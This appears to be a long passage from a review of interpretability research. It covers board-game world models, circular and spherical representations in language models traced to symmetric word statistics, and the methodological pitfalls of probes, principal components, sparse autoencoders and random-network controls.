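The scores were also hard to interpret at the time. Vafa and colleagues couldn't see these models' probabilities, so they asked for up to five judgements after each description and counted any mismatch as a failure. If a model gets each judgement right 90% of the time and its errors are independent, its answers after two matching descriptions will agree 82% of the time, and all five pairs of answers will agree only 37% of the time. At 85% accuracy, all five pairs will agree 23% of the time, which is close to GPT-4's score. Ordinary reasoning errors could therefore produce low scores even in a model that correctly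 identifies which descriptions match.

The orbit study includes a small test of later models. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the paths of planets in five simulated solar systems, with the size of the force at 10 of 450 points in each, and asked them to fill in the rest. The prompt didn't say that the numbers were forces. Most of the answers were poor, but this is at best weak evidence about the models' world models, because a model could know Newton's law and still fail to guess that it applied. These models also have stronger successors.

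### Hidden cards and conflicting rules

Unlike Othello games, ordinary text also leaves out much of what matters and mixes many sets of rules. Researchers have added both features to artificial games.

Poker adds hidden information, so a network that predicts play well should track how likely the various hidden cards are. Its representation would be a belief about the state rather than the state itself. In the poker study, the probe's estimates of the chance of winning had a correlation of 0.59 with the simulated odds, so the probe explained about 35% of the variation in those odds.

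Kamel and colleagues wanted a large set of complete real hands but found none, so they wrote a program that simulates games between six players with randomly chosen habits, such as how often they bluff. The study therefore changes the information available to the network but still uses artificial data.

Its evidence for an internal model is also weaker than the evidence from Othello. Linear probes identified the rank of a player's hand about 80% of the time, compared with 98% for nonlinear probes. Both the rank and the chance of winning were easiest to read in the earliest layers, where the network has done little processing, so a nonlinear probe might itself be working out the answer from the cards. Probing an untrained network would help rule this out, but Kamel and colleagues report no such comparison and no interventions.

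Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, mixed conflicting rules. They trained networks on 40 million random games, half from ordinary Othello and half from a variant, without labels to say which was which. They used three variants:

- In NoMidFlip, only the outermost two of the trapped discs change colour. If a move traps three discs in a row, the middle one stays as it was.
- In DelFlank, trapped discs disappear from the board, and a player may move to any empty square next to one of their own discs.
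- In Iago, the rules are those of ordinary Othello, but the names of the squares are scrambled.

The same list of moves can therefore lead to two different boards. A network could build a separate board representation for each game, and Chawla and colleagues tested whether it did. They trained one set of probes on each game and measured the cosine similarity between matching directions, such as "C3 is mine" in both. The similarity between ordinary Othello and NoMidFlip was about 0.95 in the early and late layers.

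For DelFlank, the similarity between the two sets of directions was about 0.67. Rotating one whole set to fit the other raised it above 0.90 in most layers, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because a rotation in 512 dimensions has so much freedom that even randomly shuffled directions reach 0.68. The result for Iago was clearer. Its similarity rose from 0.03, no better than chance, to 0.98 after rotation, which shows that the network had learned the same arrangement twice in different orientations.

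Interventions support the idea of a shared board. Chawla and colleagues edited discs in one game using directions learned from another, and the predictions changed almost as accurately as with the game's own directions. In this case, the representation stayed tidy despite the conflicting rules.

The network still has to track which game it is playing. Many move sequences are legal in both Othello and NoMidFlip, and after one of these a good predictor should divide its probability among the moves that either game allows. The board directions for the two games differed most for the squares where the games most often differ. A few components in the middle layers seemed to control which set of rules the network followed. Of the probability the network gave to moves legal in only one of the two games, 48% went to Othello moves before any intervention. By adjusting these components, Chawla and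 colleagues could raise that share to 68% or reduce it to 1%.

These results come from random games, one network design and one training run per mixture, and Chawla and colleagues didn't run a compression test. Their experiment shows that a network trained on an equal mixture of two rule systems can still represent the board tidily, but ordinary text has far more conventions, and they overlap.

The DelFlank mixture also gave the network almost no practice at tracking the DelFlank board on sequences that are legal in both games, although the rules define that board exactly. DelFlank allows so many more moves that only about 19 in 20 million random DelFlank games would still be legal Othello games after ten moves. On the rare sequences legal in both, a fifth-layer probe for the ordinary Othello board was about 99% accurate, while one for the DelFlank board was only 67% accurate. The same DelFlank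 probes read the board well on typical DelFlank games. When Chawla and colleagues pushed the second layer's activity toward DelFlank, the DelFlank probe's accuracy on the shared sequences rose to 77%, so the network could still recover part of that board.

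## Why months form circles and cities form maps in language models

Researchers have also found tidy shapes in large language models, which learn mostly from human writing instead of generated games. Joshua Engels and colleagues reported that language models arrange days of the week and months of the year in circles, and use these circles to calculate, for example, which day comes five days after Friday. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found something like maps and timelines in Llama-2. Linear probes on the model's activity as it processed a name alone explained 88 to 91% of the variation in the coordinates of places around the world, and 79 to 84% of the variation in the years when historical figures died.

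In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026) trace the circles of months and maps of cities to simple patterns in how people use words together. If they are right, tidy shapes are real and don't depend on toy tasks, but appear only where the data have a certain kind of symmetry.

### From word counts to a circle

The theory applies most directly to word embeddings, an older and simpler kind of language model. Programs such as word2vec give each word one fixed list of numbers, called its embedding, and learn these numbers only from which words appear near each other.

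The first step is to compare how often two words appear together with how often they would do so by chance. If Pᵢ is the frequency of word i and Pᵢⱼ is the frequency with which i and j appear close together, the normalised count is

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) / (½ (Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ))

It is 0 for two words that appear together exactly as often as chance predicts, and 2/3 for two words that appear together twice that often.

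The counts for all pairs of words form a table, or matrix. Training adjusts the embeddings until the inner product of two words' lists (the sum of the products of their matching numbers) is roughly the table's entry for that pair. With limited dimensions, the best approximation uses the table's leading eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a pattern of weights, one for each word, that changes only in scale when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is its eigenvalue, and the leading eigenvectors, which have the largest eigenvalues, account for most of the table. Each dimension of the embedding holds one of these patterns, multiplied by the square root of its eigenvalue.

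Karkada and colleagues then assume that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, so January and February co-occur in the text about as strongly as June and July. They call this translation symmetry because shifting every month by the same amount leaves the table unchanged.

An example with invented numbers shows why this leads to a circle. Suppose the entry is 1 for a month with itself and halves with each month of distance, so it is 1/2 for neighbouring months and 1/4 for months two apart. Let the months have weights that follow a cosine wave through the year: 1 for January, 0.87 for February, 0.5 for March, 0 for April, and down to −1 for July. Multiplying this pattern by the table replaces each month's weight with a sum of all twelve weights, each multiplied by the entry for its distance from that month.

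April's sum is 0, because the positive weights on one side of it cancel the negative weights on the other. January's sum is 1.98 and March's is 0.99. Every weight has grown by the same factor, 1.98, so the cosine wave is an eigenvector. This works for any table in which only distance matters, because

cos(a + b) + cos(a − b) = 2 · cos a · cos b

The two months that lie b degrees before and after a given month therefore always contribute a multiple of that month's own weight.

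A sine wave, which is the same pattern shifted by three months, has the same eigenvalue. If January is month 0, the two waves together give month m the coordinates

0.575 · cos(30° · m) and 0.575 · sin(30° · m)

which place the twelve months on a circle in calendar order. The next pair of waves goes round twice a year and has an eigenvalue of 0.98, so it forms a smaller circle with a radius of 0.405. In this example, the first pair accounts for 44% of the variation among the months and the second for 22%.

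The months look like a plain circle when only the two leading dimensions are plotted. Adding a third dimension bends the circle into a saddle, which researchers compare to a Pringle. The full representation is therefore more complex than the usual plot suggests, though it still follows a short formula.

### Timelines, maps and their flaws

Years don't wrap around as months do. Karkada and colleagues show that years also produce waves, but the leading two dimensions trace an open curve instead of a closed loop. For the 48 contiguous US states, they assumed that co-occurrence depends only on the distance between the states' centres and computed the eigenvectors numerically. The leading patterns vary slowly across the map and resemble those in Wikipedia word embeddings and in the language model Gemma 2 2B.

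These waves also explain how a linear probe can recover a date or a latitude. A sum of waves can approximate a straight line, so the probe can recover the year even if the network doesn't represent time as a straight line. The approximation improves as the probe uses more waves.

Flaws in the shapes also give clues to their causes. May sits out of place in word embeddings because "may" is also a verb, and the curve for historical years has kinks at the two world wars, about which Wikipedia has an unusual amount of text. Both flaws are what one would expect if the shapes come from word counts. But Gemma 2 2B represents 1735, 1835 and 1935 alike because of how it reads its input, one digit at a time. Its strongest pattern for the states reflects whether a name takes two tokens, as "New York" does.

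Language models can also correct some of these flaws. When Gemma read only the names of the months, May stayed out of place in every layer. When each name followed the words "The month of the year is", the distortion faded through successive layers. Context made the representation tidier than word counts alone would, which a theory of fixed embeddings can't explain.

### Why the circle survives without pairs of months

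To test whether the circle comes only from months appearing together, Karkada and colleagues reset the Wikipedia counts for pairs of months to the level expected by chance, which made all 144 entries for those pairs zero. They then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months, excluding May because the word is ambiguous, still formed a circle in the right order.

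The months still form a circle when the 144 entries for pairs of months in the co-occurrence table are set to zero, because many other words are seasonal. "Ski" appears more with December than with August, and "beach" appears more with August. An embedding with 1,000 dimensions can't reproduce all 625 million entries in the table, so it keeps the patterns that many words share. The eigenvalue of the seasonal pattern grows with the number of seasonal words, while the effect of the 144 zeros stays fixed. In theory, the circle would disappear if the embedding had enough dimensions to reproduce the zeros exactly.

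Karkada and colleagues also tried a much smaller table with only the twelve months and a few helper words. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not, as expected, since they aren't tied to a season.

Much of the vocabulary contributes to the circle, which is useful evidence that it isn't a quirk of the twelve words researchers chose. But the experiment altered the counts behind word embeddings, without retraining a large language model on text that lacks sentences mentioning two months.

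### Chords and stars

A circle is only one kind of symmetrical arrangement. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) extends the theory to any group of operations that leave the word counts unchanged. For months, the operations are shifts around the calendar. For other families of words, they may be rotations or reflections. Each group has its own set of basic waves, and the paper proves that the embeddings consist of these waves, with strengths that depend on the text.

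Storan and colleagues counted how often the 24 major and minor chords occur near each other in 371 chorales by Bach. The operations here are transposition, which moves every chord up or down by the same interval, and inversion, which reflects the scale and swaps major with minor. If neither operation changed the counts, 19 numbers would describe a table that otherwise needs 300. Those 19 numbers accounted for 82% of the variation in the table, and none of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came close to that figure.

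The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, one of major chords and one of minor chords. On the leading pair of dimensions, each semitone is a turn of 150 degrees, as on the second circle in the clock example. C and G are seven semitones apart, so going from one to the other takes 1,050 degrees, which is 30 degrees short of three full turns. The two chords therefore sit next to each other on the circle, although they are far apart on the keyboard. Musicians call this arrangement the circle of fifths, and Storan and colleagues also found it in ChordBERT, a small transformer trained on chord sequences.

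Their third case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, gave seven open models prompts such as "in star atlases X lies close to", where X was one of 188 stars, constellations and other objects. In six of the models, the eight leading dimensions of the activity showed where the objects lie on the celestial sphere. The best linear fits explained 65 to 85% of the variation in position, with a median error of 12 to 21 degrees for objects left out of the fit.

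The basic waves on a sphere are called spherical harmonics. The three simplest correspond to the x, y and z coordinates of a point, so a representation made only of these would be a plain sphere. The next set has five finer patterns, and the third has seven. Storan and colleagues reanalysed the activity of Mistral Large 2 (123 billion parameters) and found these sets in order. The first four dimensions mostly held the simplest patterns, along with a distinction between stars and constellations. The next four held the second set, and the third set came after. Five of the seven models had the same order.

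The table gives the fit for each family. The third column is the share of variation (R²) that symmetry explains. That variation is in word or chord counts for the first two rows and in the model's activity for the third. The fourth column is the average cosine similarity between actual and predicted positions.

| Family | Data | Explained by symmetry | Match with predicted shape | Match with shuffled labels |
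|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 17 million words of Wikipedia | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.35 |
| Chords | Bach chorales | 0.82 | 0.98 | – |
| Sky objects | Mistral Large 2 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.12 |
| Sky objects | Four astronomy books | – | 0.55 | 0.22 |

Storan and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that the representation is "not a sphere", because the sphere is still there in the leading dimensions, much as the circle is still part of the Pringle. But the finer patterns are a success for the theory, which predicted them even though the original study had not looked for them. The 0.49 also means that about half of the variation in how the model relates these objects depends on something other than the angle between them.

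The sky results depend heavily on the choice of prompts and books. Berdnikov and Liokumovich began with more varied prompts and kept the kinds that worked better, which asked about close neighbours and made clear that the subject was the night sky. With general prompts such as "the age of X is estimated to be", the signal almost vanished from the leading dimensions. Storan and colleagues tested 24 astronomy books and kept the four in which word counts clearly tracked positions in the sky. They had good reason to look for such books, because star guides go through the sky region by region, but the sphere in those four partly results from that selection.

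It is also unclear what the models use the sphere for. When asked for coordinates, gpt-oss-120b placed more than 70% of the objects to within one degree, even though it was the only model whose sphere was hard to find. The other models also give coordinates much more accurately than their spheres would allow, so they probably store them in some other form as well.

### Geometry that nothing seems to require

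Word counts explain which shape the months take, but not why a large network stores them as a shape. A network with enough capacity could instead memorise which words go together, like a lookup table. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2026) compared these options in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* by training networks to memorise graphs, which are collections of points joined by links.

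In one of their graphs, many separate paths lead out from a central point. The links are arbitrary facts, like the capitals of countries, so a network can't infer one from the others. If the network stored the links in a lookup table, it would have to trace a path back link by link from its end to find the first step from the centre. If its embeddings place the points on each path close together, it only has to pick the neighbour of the centre closest to the end point.

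Transformers learned to find the first step of a path on graphs of up to 50,000 points. They memorised all the links and trained on 75% of the paths, and on some graphs they then found the first step of every remaining path. Even networks trained only on individual links placed points from the same path close together, although that task did not require finding a path.

Noroozizadeh and colleagues tried and rejected several explanations:

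- The networks had room for a lookup table. On small graphs, the same kind of network learned one when the researchers froze its embeddings.
- The geometry wasn't easier to learn. On a small graph, a lookup table took two steps of training and the geometry about 100.
- The geometry wasn't much more compact. For sparse graphs such as these, the lookup table is at most twice as complex.

A partial explanation comes from a simpler, two-layer network, where training favours the leading eigenvectors of the graph even when the network has more dimensions than the graph has points. The same mathematics explains why the months form a circle. The geometry was less orderly in transformers than in the two-layer network, and the researchers suspect that transformers mix it with a lookup table. It is not yet known why the geometry prevails in deeper networks.

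This suggests that tidy representations partly reflect a tendency in the networks themselves, beyond what the task demands. But the graphs were artificial and had regular layouts, including cycles and grids. If a network's representation follows the overall layout of a graph, a regular graph will produce a tidy shape, and an irregular graph would presumably produce a more irregular one.

### How much of the map is a map

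A high probe score for places doesn't guarantee anything like a smooth map. Barenholtz (*World Properties without World Models*, 2026) repeated Gurnee and Tegmark's tests with fixed word embeddings, averaging the embeddings of the words in each name. These averages explained 50 to 59% of the variation in places' coordinates and 42 to 57% of the variation in people's year of death. The clues seem to be mundane word associations. Names of places further east had embeddings closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", while names of places further west were closer to American universities such as Purdue.

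Llama-2 did much better, scoring 88% for coordinates in the version Barenholtz tested. But always guessing the average position for a place's country scores 96%. Within countries, the latitudes predicted from Llama-2 had a correlation of only 0.35 with the true ones. The timeline was even coarser, with a correlation of 0.12 between predicted and actual years of death within a century. So most of the probe's success comes from sorting places into countries and people into centuries.

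When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the probe's training, its predictions for that continent were worse than always guessing the continent's average position. A smooth map could also fail this test if, as Karkada and colleagues propose, the probe approximates a straight line with a sum of waves. Such an approximation need not hold beyond the range of the training examples.

Barenholtz also tried fixed embeddings that stand for specific Wikipedia articles, so that places with the same name have separate embeddings. Year of death could be decoded from these about as accurately as from Llama-2. For places, the median error was about 2,450 kilometres, compared with 760 for Llama-2. The fixed embeddings have an advantage in this comparison, since Llama-2 has to infer from a name which place or person it refers to. Barenholtz concludes that successful decoding can't show that language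 models have world models, but not that they lack them.

### What this means for the choice of tasks

Months form a circle in embeddings learned from Wikipedia and in large language models, even though no researcher designed the text to produce one. Tidy shapes are therefore not just artifacts of toy models. The theory also makes specific predictions that later measurements confirmed, such as the finer patterns in the sky.

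But the theory also supports the critics' main premise, that tasks with known structure produce tidier representations than typical tasks do. Months, places and chords have an obvious order, which lets researchers check the results and also makes the word counts symmetrical. Storan and colleagues say that they chose their three families because the statistics have this symmetry, and that many families of words will lack it. Although the structure comes from ordinary text rather than the rules of a game, the researchers still knew where to look for it.

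The same problem affects claims about how common such shapes are. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) calls curved shapes "ubiquitous" in language models and adds colours and temperature as examples. It also reports that these shapes affect what models do. But it starts from concepts that vary smoothly, for which the theory predicts curves. *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) disputes even the weekday circle.

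The theory also covers only two of the four kinds of tidiness. It explains why a representation is decodable and has a simple shape, but it doesn't address whether the representation is unified or coherent. For example, a model could represent the months as a perfect circle and still do calendar arithmetic with a collection of heuristics.

Researchers can reduce the selection effect by starting from what language models do often rather than from what researchers find elegant. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) recommends this and studies how a model decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model tracks the number of characters so far along a rippled curve, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich describe how it then twists this curve to compare the count with the line width. The character count is still a variable that researchers can write down, but line breaks are routine in the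 text that models learn from, so a tidy result here is less likely to be due to the choice of task.

### Concepts without such symmetry

For a family of words with no symmetry, the embeddings still follow the leading eigenvectors of the table, but their shape depends on whatever regularities dominate the counts, and no general formula describes it. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect circles, lines or spheres for such concepts, though it doesn't predict that they will be disordered.

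The names of celestial objects provide a small test of this. In the 17 million words of Wikipedia that produced the circle of months, Storan and colleagues found almost no relation between the objects' positions and how often their names occur together (a correlation of 0.01). Most uses of those names had nothing to do with the sky. The theory depends on order in the text, which can differ from order in the world, so it gives no reason to expect a sphere in embeddings from this text, even though the objects lie on one.

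In *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, Nava and Wyart (2026) studied trees of concepts, in which an owl is a bird and a bird is an animal. They found that words closer together in such a tree appear together more often, and predicted from this that the leading dimensions would first separate large branches, such as plants and animals, and then smaller ones, such as birds and fish.

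Across thousands of 15-word trees, both word embeddings and Gemma 2B matched this prediction much better than they did with shuffled labels. Nava and Wyart conclude that this kind of order "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". However, they used only words with a single meaning and trees in which every category splits in two. Such a tree is itself symmetric, because swapping the two branches of any category leaves all the distances unchanged. The study extends the theory to a new kind of order but doesn't test concepts that lack order.

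Emotions come closer to such concepts because they have no agreed layout like the calendar's. Barenholtz used stories written by a language model that was told not to name the emotion a character felt. Averages of fixed word embeddings identified the right emotion out of twelve in 41 to 51% of the stories, compared with about 8% for uniform guessing. Decoding can therefore succeed when nobody has a shape in mind. The result doesn't show whether the emotions form a tidy arrangement, because Barenholtz didn't look for one.

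Networks may also impose some order on data that lack it. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences that combined the outputs of five hidden processes into single symbols. Tracking each process takes two dimensions, so tracking all five separately takes ten, while tracking every combination takes 3⁵ − 1, or 242. When the processes were independent, separate tracking lost no information, and the networks' activity settled into about ten dimensions.

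Shai and colleagues then made the processes depend on each other, so that describing each one separately could not fully capture them. The networks still began by tracking the processes separately, which made them less accurate, and added dimensions only gradually. In this experiment, the early representation was tidier than the data justified. If large language models do the same, some of their tidiness comes from how networks learn and not from symmetry in the text. But these networks had only four layers, and a program generated the hidden processes.

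A direct test would sample families of words without regard to their order, measure how much of each family's word counts a symmetry explains, and check whether the more symmetrical families have tidier shapes in a language model. None of these studies did this. They compared the theory only with the shapes of months, years, states, stars and evenly branching categories, whose arrangements were all already known.

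## What the methods miss and what they find in any network

Researchers found the circles of months and the sphere of stars in the dimensions along which a network's activity varies most. They usually look there first because they expect the variables that matter most for a network's output to cause the most variation. If this expectation is wrong, or if the tools find order that training didn't produce, networks will look tidier than they are on any task, including ordinary text.

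### An easy feature and a hard one

In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) tested this expectation on small networks that computed two things at once. Each input was a list of 32 binary digits. One output had to repeat a particular digit, and the other had to show whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The second task is harder because changing any one of the four digits flips the answer, so no single digit on its own helps predict it. The networks still performed both tasks perfectly, even on inputs they had never seen.

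*Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports that the easy feature explained over 50% of the variation in the last layer before the output, while the hard one explained only about 5%, even though both have the same role in that layer: each determines one yes-or-no answer.

This makes principal component analysis misleading. In a plot of the two leading dimensions, the inputs formed two clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, and the hard feature made no visible difference. Anyone who relied on the plot would think the network computes something much simpler than it does. Single units are also misleading, because most of them respond to the easy feature, and even those that carry information about the hard one tend to follow the easy one more closely.

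Comparisons between networks go wrong for the same reason. To compare two networks, researchers often measure how far apart each network's activity is for every pair of inputs, then check whether the two sets of distances correlate. Suppose a network has ten units that switch between −1 and 1 with the easy feature and one unit that does so with the hard feature. The squared distance between two inputs is then 4 if they differ only in the hard feature, 40 if they differ only in the easy feature, and 44 if they differ in both. In a network with only the ten easy units, these distances are 0, 40 and 40, and in one with only the hard unit they are 4, 0 and 4. The first network computes both features, yet its distances correlate at over 0.99 with those of the easy-only network and at −0.42 with those of the hard-only network.

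Lampinen and colleagues show the same effect in trained networks. Networks that computed both features looked very similar to networks that computed only the easy one. In another comparison, networks trained on several hard tasks looked more like networks trained on easier tasks than like other networks trained on the same hard tasks.

The gap arises partly because networks learn easy features first. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but didn't close. It also arises because a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To detect that exactly one of two digits is 1, it can check for "at least one, but not both" or for "the first without the second, or the second without the first". These methods leave different patterns in the activity, which a measurement of only the final answer misses. When the researchers trained the hard feature first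 and also counted the variation due to any combination of its four digits, the gap disappeared.

To do this, they had to know which four digits mattered. Someone who knew only that the network checked the sum of four of the 32 digits would have 35,960 possible sets to try. Researchers who study a language model rarely know even that much. Lampinen and colleagues, like Casper, warn of a "streetlight effect", in which a field concentrates on the features that give strong signals, especially if those are also the easiest to interpret.

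The researchers note that the easy features are real and affect the output, so an analysis that finds them is correct but incomplete. Similar biases appear in transformers and image networks, but some combinations of architecture, training method and task weaken or even reverse them. The researchers also accept that "bias" may be the wrong word for differences that reflect what the network computes, but they argue that these differences bias the conclusions people draw.

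Ignoring how much each direction varies wouldn't help, because most of the weaker directions are noise. In the two-feature network, at most two dimensions of the last layer can affect the output. A better check is whether the features found so far account for everything the network does. Here they don't, because the two clusters can't explain the second output. Such a gap is harder to notice in a system with much richer behaviour.

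A system can compute in an orderly way without any readable representation. Homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it, is an extreme example. Each step is systematic, but the intermediate results look like nonsense to anyone without the key. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and trained networks probably face some pressure toward simpler codes, so the example mainly shows that such computation is possible.

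### Probes that learn the task themselves

Probes can find a hard feature if the researcher has the right labels, but a successful probe may have learned the task itself instead of reading information from the network. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested for this in probes that identify parts of speech from the activity of ELMo, an early language model. They gave the same probes a control task, in which they drew one of 45 labels at random for each word in the vocabulary and used it wherever the word appeared, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe has to memorise them word by word. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

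| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Nonlinear, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large nonlinear probe's 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about ELMo, because the probe did almost as well on meaningless labels. Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real labels and on meaningless ones, can also change which layer seems to represent grammar best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). The first layer's higher accuracy may only reflect that words are easier to identify from it.

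That explanation also points to a weakness of control tasks. The random labels depend on the word, and the word can usually be recovered from a network's activity, so a high control score isn't always due to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) raises this objection after its method scored 74% on a control task. That score made the method look like the least selective probe, but the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite.

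Some findings pass a stricter control. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether an internal state from a model's written reasoning will give the right result when researchers patch it into the model. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. The control therefore shuffles the success and failure labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in Llama 3.1 and 0.26 in Qwen 2.5, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

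Even when a linear probe is selective, its success is hard to interpret for two reasons. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) points out that a probe can recover a variable almost perfectly when that variable accounts for very little of the network's activity, so a high score doesn't show that the activity is organised around it. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) proposes that linear readability results from constraints in the architecture. If so, it should appear on tidy and untidy tasks alike.

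### Dead salmon

Another control is to keep the probe and the labels but replace the trained network with one with random weights. The original Othello result passed this test easily, but other findings have done less well.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to predict the people's emotions, but it had tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests. With a 5% threshold, even 20 independent tests produce at least one false positive 64% of the time.

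For neural networks, the paper proposes running the same analysis on the trained network and on B random versions of it. If k of the random versions score at least as well as the trained one, then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

With 100 random versions, none of which matches the trained network, p is about 0.01. The paper applies this test to three kinds of probe:

- For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the language model BERT beat random guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random versions.
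- For parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random versions.
- For the coordinates of places, the random versions of the small language model Pythia-160m kept its trained word embeddings. The embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation, and random layers reduced this to 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end the trained model was clearly ahead.

A random network still passes on much of its input, including which words a review contains, and words like "dreadful" reveal a lot about sentiment. So a trained layer that fails this test may still contain the information, but the probe gives no evidence that training put it there. The result for places fits Barenholtz's finding that fixed word embeddings already contain a rough map.

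### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Researchers don't choose the variable in advance with sparse autoencoders, as they do with probes, so sparse autoencoders might seem safer. Researchers often check a feature by asking a language model to read text that activates it and write a description, such as "measurements and quantities". The model then uses the description to predict where the feature is active in new text, and a high score means the predictions are accurate.

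In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this procedure on Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of them with random weights. For the largest model, the scores of the trained and random versions overlapped. When the researchers fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, the scores fell almost to chance. The method therefore finds order only when the input has some, and text has plenty.

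A little algebra shows how that order can survive random weights. Suppose a word's embedding x is a sum of a few items from a large dictionary D, so that x = Dz and most entries of z are zero. A random layer that multiplies x by a matrix W produces

Wx = (WD)z

The same few items are active, and only their directions have changed. Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks may even make activity sparser.

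The features of random and trained networks did differ in a way that the scores didn't capture. In random networks, features mostly responded to one or a few words, whereas in trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as one would expect of more abstract concepts. Heap and colleagues therefore claim only that a high average score can't show that sparse autoencoders learn something from training, not that they learn nothing from it.

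They also mention an earlier study of chess networks in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in a trained network than in a random one. They suggest that individual concepts are rare in text, which makes them easy to pick out even after a random network has processed it, while a useful chess concept such as a fork needn't be rare. This supports the use of tasks with known structure, because it suggests that ordinary text may be more likely than board games to produce false structure in a random network.

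Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the tool instead of the network. A sparse autoencoder learns a direction for each feature and a rule for when the feature is active. They trained versions with random, fixed directions, others with random, fixed rules for detecting features, and others whose directions could move only slightly from a random start. These are some results for the language model Gemma 2 2B:

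| Measure | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random detection rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation in activity reproduced | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Detecting a concept from one feature | 0.70 | – | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Changing one fact and no others | 0.72–0.74 | up to 0.78 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

(The rows come from different types and settings of sparse autoencoder, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.)

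The close match in the third column is weaker evidence against the method than it looks. Each direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start, but it could still reach 0.6 with a meaningful direction at right angles to that start. Two random directions in a space this large typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these versions could learn a great deal. The versions with completely random parts are a fairer test, and they did clearly worse at reproducing the activity and at editing facts. They did nearly as well at detecting concepts, probably because, with more than 70,000 features, a few will match any concept by chance.

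In a separate test on artificial activity with known features, three of four types of sparse autoencoder reproduced 71% of the variation but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most common. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that networks tend to represent common features more strongly. If both effects occur in language models, a list of the features a sparse autoencoder finds will over-represent common and simple ones. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate these tools, not as a verdict on the tools themselves.

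### Features with no effect

A feature can match a real property of the task and still have no effect on the network's output. Menon, Krueger and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing (In)Abilities of SAEs via Formal Languages*, trained small transformers on three artificial languages: matched brackets, arithmetic expressions and a simple fragment of English. More than 99% of the networks' output was grammatical. The arithmetic language puts each operator before its numbers, so "+ 3" needs one more expression to be complete and "+ × 2" needs two.

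A sparse autoencoder trained on the arithmetic network's activity found what looks like part of a tidy counting mechanism, a feature that was active exactly when one more expression was needed. If the network used this feature, forcing it to its maximum should make the network stop after one more expression. But in the examples the paper gives, the network still wrote exactly the one, two, four or eight expressions it needed, whether the researchers set the feature to its maximum, zero or the negative of its maximum. Forcing an "adjective" feature in the English network also had essentially no effect.

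The arithmetic network must keep track of the missing expressions somehow, or it couldn't write correct ones. Overriding one feature may have made no difference because other features also carried the count, or because the feature only accompanied the real computation. The results also depended heavily on technical settings. When the autoencoder's reconstruction replaced the arithmetic network's activity, the network still wrote valid expressions 99.9% of the time with one way of scaling the data, but never with another.

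Menon and colleagues then added a training term that rewards features for affecting the output, and in early tests this often produced features that affected it. Because they had written the grammars, they knew what a counting feature should look like and what it should do.

### Several explanations for the same evidence

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that many of these failures arise because several incompatible explanations often fit the evidence equally well. Statisticians call a question non-identifiable if even unlimited data of the available kind can't settle it.

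In the paper's minimal example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. To test whether a circuit explains this behavior, a researcher sets every unit outside the circuit to 0 and checks whether the output stays the same. A alone, B alone, and A and B together all pass. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, because A and B are the same size and each leaves out half of the mechanism.

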